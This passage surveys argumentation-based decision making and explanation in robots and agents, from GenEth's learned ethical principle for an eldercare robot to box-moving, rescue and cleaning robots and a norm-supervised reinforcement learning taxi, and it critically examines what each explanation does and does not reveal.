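In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program they wrote that learns a ranking principle from cases. Each case compares two actions, and ethicists judge which is preferable. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. For example, notifying an overseer about a refusal might score 1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. If the ethicists judge that preventing harm matters more here, the differences are (2, −2). The program also stores the mirror image, (−2, 2), as a case that must not satisfy the principle.

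A principle is a set of clauses, each of which specifies a minimum difference for every duty. Action *x* is preferable or equal to action *y* under a clause if the difference between their scores meets every minimum in it:

score of *x* on duty *i* − score of *y* on duty *i* ≥ *u*ᵢ, for every duty *i*

The program finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from positive and negative examples. It starts with minimums so low that every case and its mirror image satisfy the principle, then raises them until no mirror image does. If this also excludes a genuine case, the program adds another clause to cover it.

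Anderson and Anderson's worked example concerns when a car should take control from its driver. It begins with three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. The differences are (0, 0, 2), and one clause, (−2, −2, −1), is enough. In the second case, the driver is weaving with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The differences are (0, 2, −2), which the first clause would reject, so the program replaces it with two, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). Under the second of these, an action is preferable if it is at least one degree better at keeping the car in its lane, whatever the effect on autonomy.

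Two cases can also have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the scores must miss a relevant difference between the cases, so the ethicists have to add a duty or use a wider range of scores.

The care robot's principle has ten clauses. With the duties in the order of the list above, two of them are:

*u*₅ = (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

*u*₇ = (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0)

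Clause 5 favours an action that is at most one degree worse on readiness and no worse on any other duty. Clause 7 favours an action that is at least one degree better on harm, provided that it is no worse on immobility, at most one degree worse on commitments, and at most two degrees worse on good. Its minimum difference for autonomy is −4, which imposes no limit because scores run from −2 to 2. Preventing one degree of harm can therefore outweigh any loss of autonomy.

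To compare warning the patient with charging, the robot subtracts the scores for charging from those for warning, which gives (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0). This difference meets every minimum in clause 7. The reverse difference, (0, 1, −2, 0, 0, 1, 0), meets none of the ten clauses in full, so warning is preferable. After comparing the other pairs in the same way, the robot ranks warning first, followed by notifying, seeking a task, charging, engaging and reminding.

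### Turning the ranking into arguments

Liao and colleagues express this ranking in assumption-based argumentation. The argument for warning assumes that the scores for warning are acceptable and concludes that the robot should warn the patient. An objection would have to show that some clause ranks another action with acceptable scores above warning.

They build arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, which leaves out reminding and engaging. The other four actions have one argument each, and the principle produces six objections:

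| Objection | Clause | Arguments attacked | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning is preferable to charging | 7 | For charging | Yes |
| Notifying is preferable to charging | 7 | For charging | No |
| Seeking a task is preferable to charging | 4 | For charging | No |
| Warning is preferable to notifying | 5 | For notifying, and both objections that rely on notifying | Yes |
| Warning is preferable to seeking a task | 7 | For seeking a task, and the objection that relies on it | Yes |
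| Notifying is preferable to seeking a task | 7 | For seeking a task, and the objection that relies on it | No |

An objection assumes that the preferred action's scores are acceptable, so it fails if they are not. For example, once the robot accepts that warning is preferable to notifying, it can no longer use notifying to rule out charging. Nothing attacks the argument for warning or the three objections that rely on warning. These four arguments defeat the other six and form the only extension, so even a sceptical reasoner accepts the argument for warning.

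The explanation for a rejected action is the accepted argument that defeats it. The robot did not charge because warning is preferable under clause 7 and has acceptable scores. Liao and colleagues explain that preventing one degree of harm is preferable to one degree of readiness, even if one degree of autonomy is lost. They leave out the duty to do good, since both actions violate it equally. They also leave out that charging violates the harm duty, so the two actions actually differ by two degrees on that duty.

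The explanation of the chosen action is less informative. The robot warned the patient because nothing attacks the assumption that the scores for warning are acceptable. Under Fan and Toni's definition, the explanation would contain only the argument for warning, which amounts to a row of seven numbers. It would omit the three accepted objections to other actions, which are more informative, because they do not defend the argument for warning, which has no attackers. A carer would learn more by asking why the robot did not charge than by asking why it gave the warning.

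Liao and colleagues interpret the accepted scores to mean that reducing harm overrides the violations of good and autonomy. The comparison with seeking a task gives better evidence of this. Warning is two degrees better on harm and two worse on good, which is the largest loss of good that clause 7 allows. If seeking a task did much good instead of some, the clause would not apply and no other clause would favour either action. The framework would then accept both actions together, without showing which one the robot should do.

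### How closely the arguments match the robot's decision

The robot chooses by ranking its actions, and the argument graph translates that ranking. In Čyras and colleagues' classification, this makes the explanation post hoc but complete, provided the translation is exact. Liao and colleagues offer a proof that it is. An action can come first in the robot's ranking if and only if a credulous reasoner can accept it in the framework. If only one action can come first, the framework has a single complete extension, which contains the argument for that action.

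The proof requires an argument for every action that could win, but the rule that leaves out actions satisfying no duty can exclude a winning one. Liao and colleagues justify the rule by claiming that such an action is always less preferable than one that satisfies a duty. Suppose the robot could also stand by, with a score of 0 on every duty, and that warning and notifying were unavailable. Under clause 7, standing by is preferable to both charging and seeking a task, because each of those violates the duty to minimise harm. The robot would stand by, but the framework would contain no argument for standing by and would accept the argument for seeking a task. Building an argument for every action would fix this.

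### When the robot's readings contradict each other

So far, the robot has treated its perceptions as facts, which leaves it as vulnerable to mistaken beliefs as an X-CORE agent. Liao and colleagues add a step in which the robot argues about what it perceives before choosing an action.

In their example, the robot perceives that it is time for a medication reminder, that it has reminded the patient, and that the patient has refused. It also perceives that its battery is low, fully charged, and abnormal. The battery cannot be both low and fully charged, but the robot could still use both readings to calculate duty scores, and nothing in the original design would detect the contradiction.

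The new step treats "low battery", "fully charged" and "the battery is normal" as assumptions, and adds three rules:

- If the battery is low, it is not fully charged.
- If the battery is fully charged and normal, it is not low.
- The battery is abnormal.

Because the third rule has no conditions, it states a fact. The rules and assumptions produce six arguments:

| Argument | Assumptions | Conclusion | Accepted? |
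|---|---|---|---|
| *Y*₁ | fully charged | fully charged | No |
| *Y*₂ | low battery | low battery | Yes |
| *Y*₃ | normal battery | normal battery | No |
| *Y*₄ | low battery | not fully charged | Yes |
| *Y*₅ | fully charged, normal battery | not low battery | No |
| *Y*₆ | none | abnormal battery | Yes |

*Y*₄ and *Y*₅ attack each other, since each contradicts an assumption of the other. *Y*₆ has no assumptions, so nothing can attack it, and it defeats *Y*₃ and *Y*₅, which both assume that the battery is normal. With *Y*₅ defeated, nothing attacks *Y*₂ or *Y*₄, so the robot accepts that its battery is low and rejects the reading that it is full. It can explain this in the same way as an action, by saying that it disbelieved the "fully charged" reading because the battery was both low and abnormal.

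Without the fact that the battery is abnormal, the contradiction would remain. One preferred extension would contain "low battery" and another "fully charged", and neither reading would be in the grounded extension. Liao and colleagues define a justified situation only when the robot can settle every assumption, so the robot would have no justified set of perceptions from which to calculate its scores. A real robot would need a default for these cases, such as acting as though its battery were low.

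The rules also let an abnormal battery cast doubt on "fully charged" but not on "low battery". Whoever wrote the rules chose this precaution, which is sensible for a robot that should not run out of power beside a patient. If the fault detector is wrong, the robot will give a clear explanation for rejecting a correct reading.

After concluding that its battery is low, the robot recalculates its action matrix. Charging now scores 2 on readiness instead of 1, while reminding and engaging score −2 instead of −1. Warning still ranks first, so in this example the contradiction does not affect what the robot does.

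It does affect one lower comparison. Liao and colleagues state that the rules for comparing actions stay the same, but their numbers produce an additional one. Charging is now three degrees better on readiness than seeking a task and two degrees worse on good, which exactly meets clause 9, (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0). Under clause 4, (0, −3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), seeking a task is still preferable. If those were the only two actions with arguments, they would defeat each other, and each would have its own preferred extension. The robot could do either, and its explanation could show only that its choice was permissible.

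### What the demonstrations establish

Liao and colleagues support their method with proofs and worked examples. They report no user test, so there is no evidence that a patient or nurse would understand these explanations or find them useful. They also do not report how often the robot's perceptions, duty scores or final choices are correct.

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes both a simulated and a physical version of the robot. The Andersons had already built a simpler prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. As they explained in Scientific American, it used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take a medication. These robots show that a machine can choose its actions by applying such a principle, but not whether the principle gives good answers.

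The closest thing to an accuracy measure is a test of principles that the same learning program produced for four other problems, which concerned medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. On each question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

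This "Ethical Turing Test" is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentage. One of the five ethicists belonged to the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%, and the most sceptical ethicist agreed on 75%. The program had also learned from the cases used in 60% of the questions. Its principles had to reproduce the answers to those cases, so these questions tested whether other ethicists accepted the answers it had been given. The test did not cover the care robot's ten-clause principle.

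### Whether the principle is right

Suppose a patient asks why the robot reported him to a nurse, and the robot answers that its principle ranks preventing harm above respecting his autonomy. He might reply that he objects to that ranking. The explanation shows that the action follows from the principle and the duty scores, but it doesn't give him a reason to accept either.

In *GenEth*, the Andersons propose tracing the clause that decided a comparison back to the cases that produced it. The robot could then defend its action by analogy, citing a similar case and what ethicists judged to be right in it. The patient could examine the comparison and might find a relevant difference in his own case. Liao and colleagues leave adding this link to their argumentation framework for future work, so their explanations do not yet trace the clause back to its cases.

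Even with the link in place, the case would show what ethicists had agreed on, which may not settle whether they were right. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) ask how AI systems can reflect *valid* ethical principles. A survey of experts cannot establish validity on its own. The Andersons rely on consensus. They expect ethicists to agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another, and they hold that a machine should make no decision where there is no consensus.

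That restriction is a good one, but it depends on how much consensus there is. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that people don't agree on a correct moral theory, and draw their robot's cases from several ethical frameworks. The Andersons can reasonably reply that people often agree about a case while disagreeing about theory. Their own test supports this for medication reminders, but the most disagreement was over whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

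In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) use argumentation both to choose and to explain the actions of a hospital robot that must either answer a patient's request or recharge. They assume that somebody has already justified the robot's principles, but they do argue for having explicit principles. A robot that maximised expected benefit might leave a dying patient and go to recharge so that it could resuscitate others later. Even people who accept the calculation might not trust a robot they had seen do this.

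Patients may also weigh the duties differently from ethicists. Laakasuo and co-authors asked 30 people in a field study and a total of 2,150 in four experiments about a nurse ordered by a doctor to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. Participants accepted forced medication less from a robot nurse than from a human one, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's autonomy. This result raises doubts about clause 7, which puts no limit on how much autonomy the robot may sacrifice to prevent one degree of harm. It does not show that the care robot is wrong, because forced medication is much more serious than a warning or a call to a nurse.

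Argumentation would be a natural way to raise that doubt. Liao and colleagues note that arguments could in principle attack the clauses as well as the duty scores, but for simplicity they allow attacks only on the scores. The patient can therefore dispute how much harm his refusal would cause, but he cannot argue within the framework that the decision should be his.

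## A box-moving robot whose evidence activates arguments

The care robot builds new arguments from recalculated duty scores whenever its perceptions change. In a dynamic argumentation framework, the designer instead specifies in advance every argument the agent could need, and the current evidence determines which ones it can use. Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2017), in *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, apply this framework to a robot that clears a room by carrying boxes to a storage area, the store, and has to decide which box to move next.

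The robot compares boxes on three criteria. It prefers a box near itself, then a box near the store, then a small box, and a higher criterion always overrides a lower one.

### The working set and the evidence

Formally, a dynamic argumentation framework is a tuple ⟨E, W, ⋈, pref⟩:

- E is the evidence, a consistent set of facts that the agent treats as beyond dispute.
- W is the working set, which contains every argument the agent could use.
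- ⋈ is the conflict relation, which links arguments with contradictory claims.
- pref is a preference function that picks the stronger of two conflicting arguments, or neither.

If pref picks one of two conflicting arguments, that argument attacks the other and the other does not attack back.

Each argument is a single step from premises to a claim. The premise that box 1 is nearer to the robot than box 2 leads to two claims, that box 1 is better than box 2 and that box 2 is not better than box 1, and each claim belongs to a separate argument. Three boxes make six ordered pairs, and each pair has two arguments for each of the three criteria, which gives 36 arguments. Another six cover pairs of boxes that match on every criterion, in which case neither box is better, bringing the working set to 42.

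An argument is active when the evidence satisfies all its premises. X-CORE leaves this check to a verifier. The evidence has to be consistent, so it could not contain the care robot's claims that its battery was low and that it was full. A designer would have to enter these claims as readings, such as "the gauge shows full", and add arguments with the readings as premises and the state of the battery as the conclusion.

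Such arguments can form chains. Suppose the box robot had one argument from "there is water in the aisle" to "the aisle is blocked", and another from "the aisle is blocked" to "box 1 is out of reach". If the evidence includes the water, the first argument is active and its claim activates the second, even though no sensor has detected a blocked aisle. An opposing argument, such as "the water is shallow, so the aisle is not blocked", can break the chain at its first step.

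If a sensor reports that the aisle is clear, the first argument becomes inactive, because an active argument may not contradict the evidence. It also becomes inactive if a sensor reports directly that the aisle is blocked, because its claim is then already a fact that the second argument can use. Ferretti and colleagues also forbid circular chains and chains that contain conflicting arguments. Their box robot needs no chains, because each of its arguments moves directly from a comparison to a claim about which box is better.

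### How the choice changes with the evidence

In the running example, box 1 is nearest to the robot, then box 2, then box 3. Box 2 is nearest to the store, then box 1, then box 3. Boxes 1 and 2 are the same size, and both are smaller than box 3. These comparisons put eight facts into the evidence, and each fact activates two arguments, so 16 of the 42 arguments are active.

Box 3 is worse than both other boxes on every criterion, so the only conflict is between boxes 1 and 2. One argument is that box 1 is better because it is nearer to the robot, and another is that it is not better because box 2 is nearer to the store. The preference function selects the first argument because distance from the robot has priority.

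An argument is warranted if every argument that attacks it is defeated. The robot checks this with a tree much like Fan and Toni's dispute trees, except that it lists every attack on both sides. In the box example, every attack runs from a higher criterion to a lower one, so the graph has no loops and the warranted arguments are the grounded extension. Their claims are the justified conclusions, here that box 1 is better than boxes 2 and 3, and that box 2 is better than box 3.

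Two decision rules turn these conclusions into a choice:

- Choose a box if it is better than some other box and no box is better than it.
- Choose two boxes together if neither is better than the other and no box is better than either.

The first rule selects box 1. The second matters when all the boxes on offer are equally good, because the first applies only if one box is better than another.

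Now suppose the robot drives across the room and ends up nearer to box 2 than to box 1, with box 3 still farthest away. One fact in the evidence changes. Two arguments become inactive, two others become active, and the remaining 38 keep their status.

| | Before the robot moves | After the robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest box to the robot | box 1 | box 2 |
| Nearest box to the store | box 2 | box 2 |
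| Choice | box 1 | box 2 |
| Why it beats the runner-up | it is nearer to the robot | it is nearer to the robot and to the store |
| Objection it overcomes | box 2 is nearer to the store | none |

The designer can also change the robot's choice without changing the evidence. When Ferretti and colleagues prioritize distance from the store over distance from the robot, the original room has the same 16 active arguments, but the attacks between boxes 1 and 2 reverse and the robot chooses box 2.

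A second room contains boxes 4 and 5, which match on every criterion, and box 6, which is larger, nearer to the robot and farther from the store. With distance from the store as the first criterion, boxes 4 and 5 are both acceptable. The robot can carry only one of them, and no argument explains which one it picks.

A warranted argument does not always belong in an explanation. In the same room, the objection that box 6 is nearer to the robot defeats the argument that box 4 is better than box 6 because it is smaller. The argument that box 4 is nearer to the store defeats that objection, so the argument about size is warranted. But box 4 would still beat box 6 if the two were the same size. Ferretti and colleagues do not specify which warranted arguments the robot should report. Fan and Toni's definition would give only the argument about the store, since nothing attacks it.

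### What the theorems guarantee

Ferretti and colleagues prove that the robot's choices are rational in the sense used in classical decision theory. For any two boxes, the framework justifies either a preference or a tie. The preferences are also transitive, so if box 1 is at least as good as box 2, and box 2 at least as good as box 3, then box 1 is at least as good as box 3. The robot therefore chooses exactly the boxes that are at least as good as every other box on offer.

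The choices also satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether observed choices are consistent. Suppose the robot chooses only box 1 when offered boxes 1 and 2. If somebody adds box 3, the robot can switch to box 3 but not to box 2.

These results are less impressive than they sound because the criteria have a strict order, so the highest-ranked criterion on which two boxes differ always decides between them. A short program that sorted the boxes by distance from the robot, then distance from the store, then size would make the same choices. The arguments also record which objections to the chosen box were defeated, which the sorted list would not show.

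The proofs also depend on ties being exact. Suppose the robot treats distances within 10 cm as equal, and boxes A, B and C are 100, 108 and 116 cm away. A beats C on distance from the robot, while A ties with B and B ties with C. If C is nearest to the store and A is farthest from it, then C beats B and B beats A. Every box now has a better rival, so neither decision rule applies and the robot chooses nothing. This case meets Ferretti and colleagues' requirement that no single criterion produce cyclic preferences, because the cycle appears only when two criteria combine. A real robot with imprecise sensors could easily encounter such a cycle.

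A strict order cannot weigh amounts either, so a box that is 1 cm nearer to the robot beats one that is 10 metres nearer to the store. Ferretti and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express quantitative trade-offs. They argue that it is easier to adjust when preferences change, because the robot only needs a new order of criteria, whereas a utility function might need recalculating. They also argue that people can discuss and criticise arguments more easily than a formula. They support the framework with proofs and worked examples, but they do not test this claim on users.

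### What it costs to write and update the arguments

The designer chooses the criteria and their order, and a template generates the 42 arguments. For *n* boxes and *m* criteria, the working set has (2*m* + 1) × *n*(*n* − 1) arguments. With three criteria, ten boxes give 630 arguments and fifty boxes give 17,150. The template works because every argument in the example has the same form. An agent that reasoned about wet floors and blocked aisles would need somebody to write those arguments by hand, as in X-CORE.

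When the evidence changes, the robot must recompute which arguments are active and warranted, then reapply its decision rules. Ferretti and colleagues report no running times and give no method for partial updates. In their example such a method would be simple, because arguments conflict only if they compare the same two boxes. If somebody moves one of ten boxes, only the nine pairs that include it need checking, out of 45. But when the robot itself moves, as a box-moving robot does most of the time, its distance from every box changes and all 45 pairs may need checking.

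In a less tidy graph, one new argument can affect many others. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) studies how adding an argument alters the extensions. More recent work tries to reuse earlier results. *Evidential-Based Higher-Order Set Argumentation Framework* (2026) describes a method that divides an evidence-based framework's graph into layers and works through them from the bottom up, which reduces recomputation after an update. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026) tests its method on sequences of 1,000 problems, each sequence produced by making random changes to one framework. That test counts all the complete extensions, which is much harder than finding the single grounded extension the box robot needs.

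### An agent that argues about its goals

The box robot's job is fixed, so it has no arguments about whether to move boxes at all. Other agents have to choose among goals. The best-known design for them is the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires (goals it could pursue) and intentions (goals to which it has committed). Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-Based Agents that Explain Their Decisions*, point out that an explanation of how a desire became an intention has only one step in this model. They use an extended version, which Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri proposed in 2007, where a goal has to pass four stages:

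| Stage | A goal passes if | Who supplies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | an accepted argument gives a reason to pursue it | the programmer |
| Evaluation | no accepted argument rules it out | the programmer |
| Deliberation | it is compatible with the other goals, or is the most valuable | the model |
| Checking | the agent has a plan for it and the conditions are right | the model |

In one example, a rescue robot called Bob searches a disaster area, taking severely injured people to hospital and everybody else to a shelter. He finds a man with an open fracture of the arm. According to his rules, a fracture is usually a severe injury, a fractured arm usually is not, and an open fracture always is. The first two rules produce arguments that attack each other. The third resolves the conflict, so Bob activates the goal of taking the man to hospital.

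This result requires the argument from the open fracture to attack the argument from the arm, with no attack in the other direction. In the full graph for this stage, Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues show attacks in both directions, which would create a second preferred extension where the injury is not severe and the man goes to the shelter. The graph that Bob stores for his explanation omits the attack on the open fracture argument, which gives the intended result.

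### Partial and complete explanations

After each stage, Bob stores the goal's new status together with the arguments and attacks that bear on it. A partial explanation contains only the accepted arguments from these records, while a complete explanation contains each stored graph in full, including the rejected arguments and the attacks.

Suppose somebody asks why Bob took the man to hospital instead of sending him to the shelter. The partial explanation is that the man had a fractured bone, the fracture was in his arm and it was open, so he was severely injured and Bob took him to hospital. The complete explanation adds that a fractured arm might not have counted as severe, but an open fracture always does.

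The partial explanation includes the accepted fact that the fracture is in the arm. It doesn't explain why the location matters, because the argument that relies on it was rejected. Fan and Toni's definition would allow a shorter explanation, that the man had an open fracture, which is always severe.

A nurse admitting the patient probably needs only the partial explanation. A rescue worker who would have sent a man with a broken arm to the shelter needs the complete one, because it addresses that objection. A programmer checking whether the rules interact as intended needs it too. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues consider the complete explanation more accurate, especially for explaining why Bob did not send the man to the shelter, but they did not test either type on people.

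By their definition, both types should draw on all four stages, but their sample answers use only the first. They therefore leave out the most questionable step in the decision, which comes at the evaluation stage. Bob believes that no hospital bed is available, but he also knows that a new supply of beds has arrived, which suggests that one is. The two arguments attack each other, which gives two preferred extensions. Bob picks the extension in which a bed is available because the other would block his goal.

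Bob therefore decides whether a bed is available by choosing the answer that lets him carry on. Driving to the hospital may still be the right decision, since a severely injured man has little to gain from waiting. But if Bob arrives and there is no bed, investigators will want to know that he had evidence of this and went anyway. A complete explanation that followed the definition would include that evidence, whereas a partial one would include only the claim that a bed was available.

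Bob cannot explain some of his decisions. For example, he has also received a call for help from another zone. The goal of going there passes the first two stages but not the third, because no argument shows that it is compatible with his other goals or that it is the most valuable. The stored graph for that stage is empty, so if the caller asks why he did not come, Bob can say only that he did not choose the goal.

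The rules can also leave a gap that neither type of explanation reveals. One evaluation rule prevents Bob from taking anyone who weighs more than 80 kg to hospital. The man weighs 70 kg, but if he weighed 81 kg, Bob would reject the hospital because of his weight and the shelter because of his injury, and would have no goal that helped the man. Bob could explain each rejection correctly, but somebody would still have to notice that the programmer had forgotten a third option.

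### Whether the explanation covers the goal or the action

Choosing which goals to pursue and choosing how to achieve them are separate parts of practical reasoning. The box robot can explain its choice of action, such as moving box 1 instead of box 2, but not why it is clearing the room. Bob can explain why he chose the goal of taking the man to hospital, but not why he chose one route or way of carrying him over another, because his checking stage records only that he has a plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) explains individual actions using an agent's desires, beliefs and preferences, without an argument graph.

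*An Argumentation-Based Approach for Explaining Goal Selection in Intelligent Agents* (Morveli-Espinoza, Tacla and Jasinski, 2020) comes closer to covering both. Its example is a cleaning robot with dirt to remove and a technical fault to repair. The robot can clean by picking up the dirt or by mopping, and it can go to a workshop or have a mechanic come to it. It has 90 units of battery. Picking up the dirt would use 70 and the trip to the workshop 30, so the robot cannot do both.

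The arguments in this system represent plans, and two goals conflict if every plan for one conflicts with every plan for the other. Steps such as mopping count as goals too, each with a preference value. The robot looks for the set of compatible goals with the highest total value. It decides to clean by mopping and to have the mechanic come, for a total of 2.15. Picking up the dirt instead of mopping would have given 2.10.

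The robot can therefore explain its choice of action, mopping, as well as why it is cleaning. The partial and complete explanations are the same for four of its five goals. For the rejected goal of picking up the dirt, only the complete explanation includes the argument in its favour, that it is preferable to going to the workshop.

These explanations classify a conflict as one over resources but do not report the battery figures. The cleaning robot can report that it prefers mopping to picking up the dirt, but it has no argument for why mopping scores 0.8 and picking up 0.75. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues leave questions about the exact point of conflict for future work. *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents* (Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla, 2023) later begins work on contrastive explanations for the same kind of agent, and its method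 so far selects the beliefs an explanation would contain.

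## A reinforcement learning agent supervised by norms

A reinforcement learning agent learns for itself how valuable each action is, which makes its preferences even harder to explain than the cleaning robot's. The agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of the environment so as to maximize long-run reward.

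Reinforcement learning alone does not stop an agent from breaking a rule when doing so earns more reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) therefore presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that adds a supervisor that uses argumentation to reason about norms, which are rules that oblige, permit or forbid something. The main example is a self-driving taxi that has to collect passengers without speeding or stopping on the road.

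### Three earlier systems

π-NoCCHIO combines parts of three earlier designs. The first is AJAR, which gives a learning agent one judge for each moral value. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's 2022 doctoral thesis, credits Alcaraz with work on this method during an internship. After each action, a judge computes an extension from its active arguments and counts the accepted ones for and against the action. In one scoring rule, three arguments for and one against give 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. AJAR then merges the judges' scores with the reward for the task into a single number.

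The merged number lets the agent trade a moral value against success at its task. Alcaraz accepts this for ethics, where compromise is often reasonable, but not for norms, which an agent is supposed to follow whether or not it benefits from doing so.

The second system, Jiminy, is a moral advisor that represents each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the legal system, with a software model called an avatar. Before the agent acts, the avatars argue about what it may do. Jiminy therefore has to reason in real time and cannot learn from what happens after the agent acts. The avatars are also kept on the agent itself, where a rival could read the manufacturer's confidential reasons.

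The third approach is Emery Neufeld's norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent learns to estimate the future reward and future norm violations of each action, and it considers the violations first. Someone has to supply all the norms in advance, and the basic version has only simple ways to handle conflicts between them.

In π-NoCCHIO, avatars like Jiminy's argue about each norm, and an agent like Neufeld's learns from their verdict. The method of connecting the avatars to the agent comes from AJAR. The avatars judge the state the agent has reached, so they do not need to predict the effects of an action.

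### How the judge decides whether a norm applies

In Alcaraz's worked example, a taxi has stopped on a city road beside an almost empty car park. The example has two norms, a ban on speeding and a ban on stopping on the road, and two avatars, one for the taxi company and one for law enforcement.

The system first turns the raw state into facts. Some come from simple tests, such as whether the speed is above the limit, and others could come from a trained classifier that reads a camera image. Each avatar has rules that turn facts into arguments, which do the work of verifiers. In this state, they produce six arguments:

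| Fact | Argument | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| the vehicle is a taxi | the vehicle is a taxi | taxi company |
| there is little traffic | no traffic | taxi company |
| the vehicle is in a city | no exceptions in cities | law enforcement |
| a car park within 40 m has at least 10 free spaces | parking spot near | law enforcement |
| the vehicle is on the road | the ban on stopping applies | both |
| none needed | the ban on speeding applies | both |

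The avatars hold other arguments that are inactive here. "Not in service", for example, would need the taxi to be off duty.

The judge then builds a separate graph for each norm, in which the norm is an argument. In the speeding graph, "no traffic" attacks the ban and "no exceptions in cities" attacks "no traffic". Nothing attacks the argument about cities, so the grounded extension contains that argument and the ban, and so the ban applies even though the road is nearly empty. On a similar road outside the city, "no traffic" would have no attacker, and the taxi could slightly exceed the limit without violating the norm.

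In the stopping graph, "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks the ban on stopping, since taxis need to let people in and out. "Parking spot near" attacks that exception, so this ban applies too.

Finally, the judge checks whether the taxi complied. It returns 0 for speeding, because the taxi is stationary, and −1 for stopping. If an exception defeats a norm, the agent receives no penalty for doing what the norm would otherwise forbid.

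Two arguments can also attack each other and leave the norm undecided. The judge then uses a ranking of the stakeholders to remove one of the attacks. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as not applying. An unresolved conflict kept the robot waiting in the lift example, but here it lets the taxi act, because the ban is in doubt and not the action. A designer who wants a cautious taxi would need to reverse this default.

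### From the verdict to the action

The agent stores its estimates as Q-values. For an action *a* in state *s*, Q_R(*s*, *a*) is the reward it expects from taking *a* and then following its best policy, and Q_V(*s*, *a*) is the corresponding sum of violation signals. After each step, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (signal + γ × best Q in the next state − Q(*s*, *a*))

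α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor, which makes later signals count for less when it is below 1. Alcaraz recommends setting γ to 1 for violations in environments that end, so that distant but inevitable violations count in full. Suppose the taxi begins with Q_V = 0 for stopping, α is 0.05 and no further violations follow. The first −1 from the judge moves the estimate to −0.05 and the second moves it to −0.0975. After many repetitions, the estimate approaches −1.

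Once trained, the taxi might have these estimates when a customer is waiting and a parking spot is near:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations signal |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 100 | −1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, which are driving at 30 and at 50. From these it picks the one with the higher expected reward, so it drives at 50 to the parking spot. This is called lexicographic selection because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are equal. If every action leads to a violation, the agent still acts, but chooses among those with the fewest.

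A taxi that used a single merged score would behave differently. If each violation subtracted 30 points, stopping would still be worth 70 and the taxi would stop. Any penalty below 40 would have this result, and a larger customer payment would require a larger penalty to prevent the stop. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes a method that also separates the two aims. It combines multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several aims at once, with "restraining bolts" that steer the agent towards normative behaviour.

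Under strict selection, an expected violation signal of −0.001 is enough to rule out a much more rewarding action, even if the difference is only an estimation error. Alcaraz therefore offers a second version with a tolerance margin, δ. Suppose three actions have expected violation signals of 0, −0.2 and −1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict agent takes the first. With δ = 0.3, the first two are allowed, and the agent takes the second because its reward is higher. The margin applies separately to each decision, so the rule does not prevent an agent from committing one tolerated violation after another.

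Alcaraz and Ceci explore similar compromises with two parameters, reluctance and prudence. Changing these parameters shifts a learning agent between utilitarian behaviour, based on consequences, and deontological behaviour, based on duties.

### Why the norm applied and why the taxi drove on

Somebody who asks why the taxi did not stop for the customer may want to know why the ban on stopping applied there, or why the taxi chose to drive at 50 km/h. The judge's graph contains the answer to the first question, and Fan and Toni's definition selects the relevant part. The ban applied because there was a parking spot nearby, which removed the exception for taxis. The graph has no argument about choosing 50 over 30, since that choice came from reward estimates learned over a long period of trial and error.

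In Čyras and colleagues' terms, the graph is an intrinsic explanation of the verdict, because the judge computed the verdict from it, but a post hoc explanation of the action, because the trained taxi does not use the avatars. Alcaraz suggests removing the avatars before deployment to keep the stakeholders' reasons private. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to see which norms applied. Alcaraz claims only that this would provide hints about why the agent acted as it did.

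That modest claim is right. Suppose the taxi stops on the road beside the car park, and the reconnected judge reports a violation. The taxi may have misjudged the situation because it rarely met it in training, it may have expected more violations from every other action, or its tolerance margin may have allowed the violation. The norm graph is identical in all three cases, so it cannot show why the taxi stopped there.

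The two sets of estimates allow a rough test of whether norms influenced a choice. An investigator can ignore the violations column and see which action has the highest reward. In the table above, that action is stopping, so the expected violations changed the taxi's decision. If the most rewarding action had also been free of violations, the ban would still have applied, but citing it would not explain what the taxi did. The basic version adds all violations together, so this test cannot identify which norm mattered. Alcaraz notes that designers can give each norm its own signal, which would help identify it.

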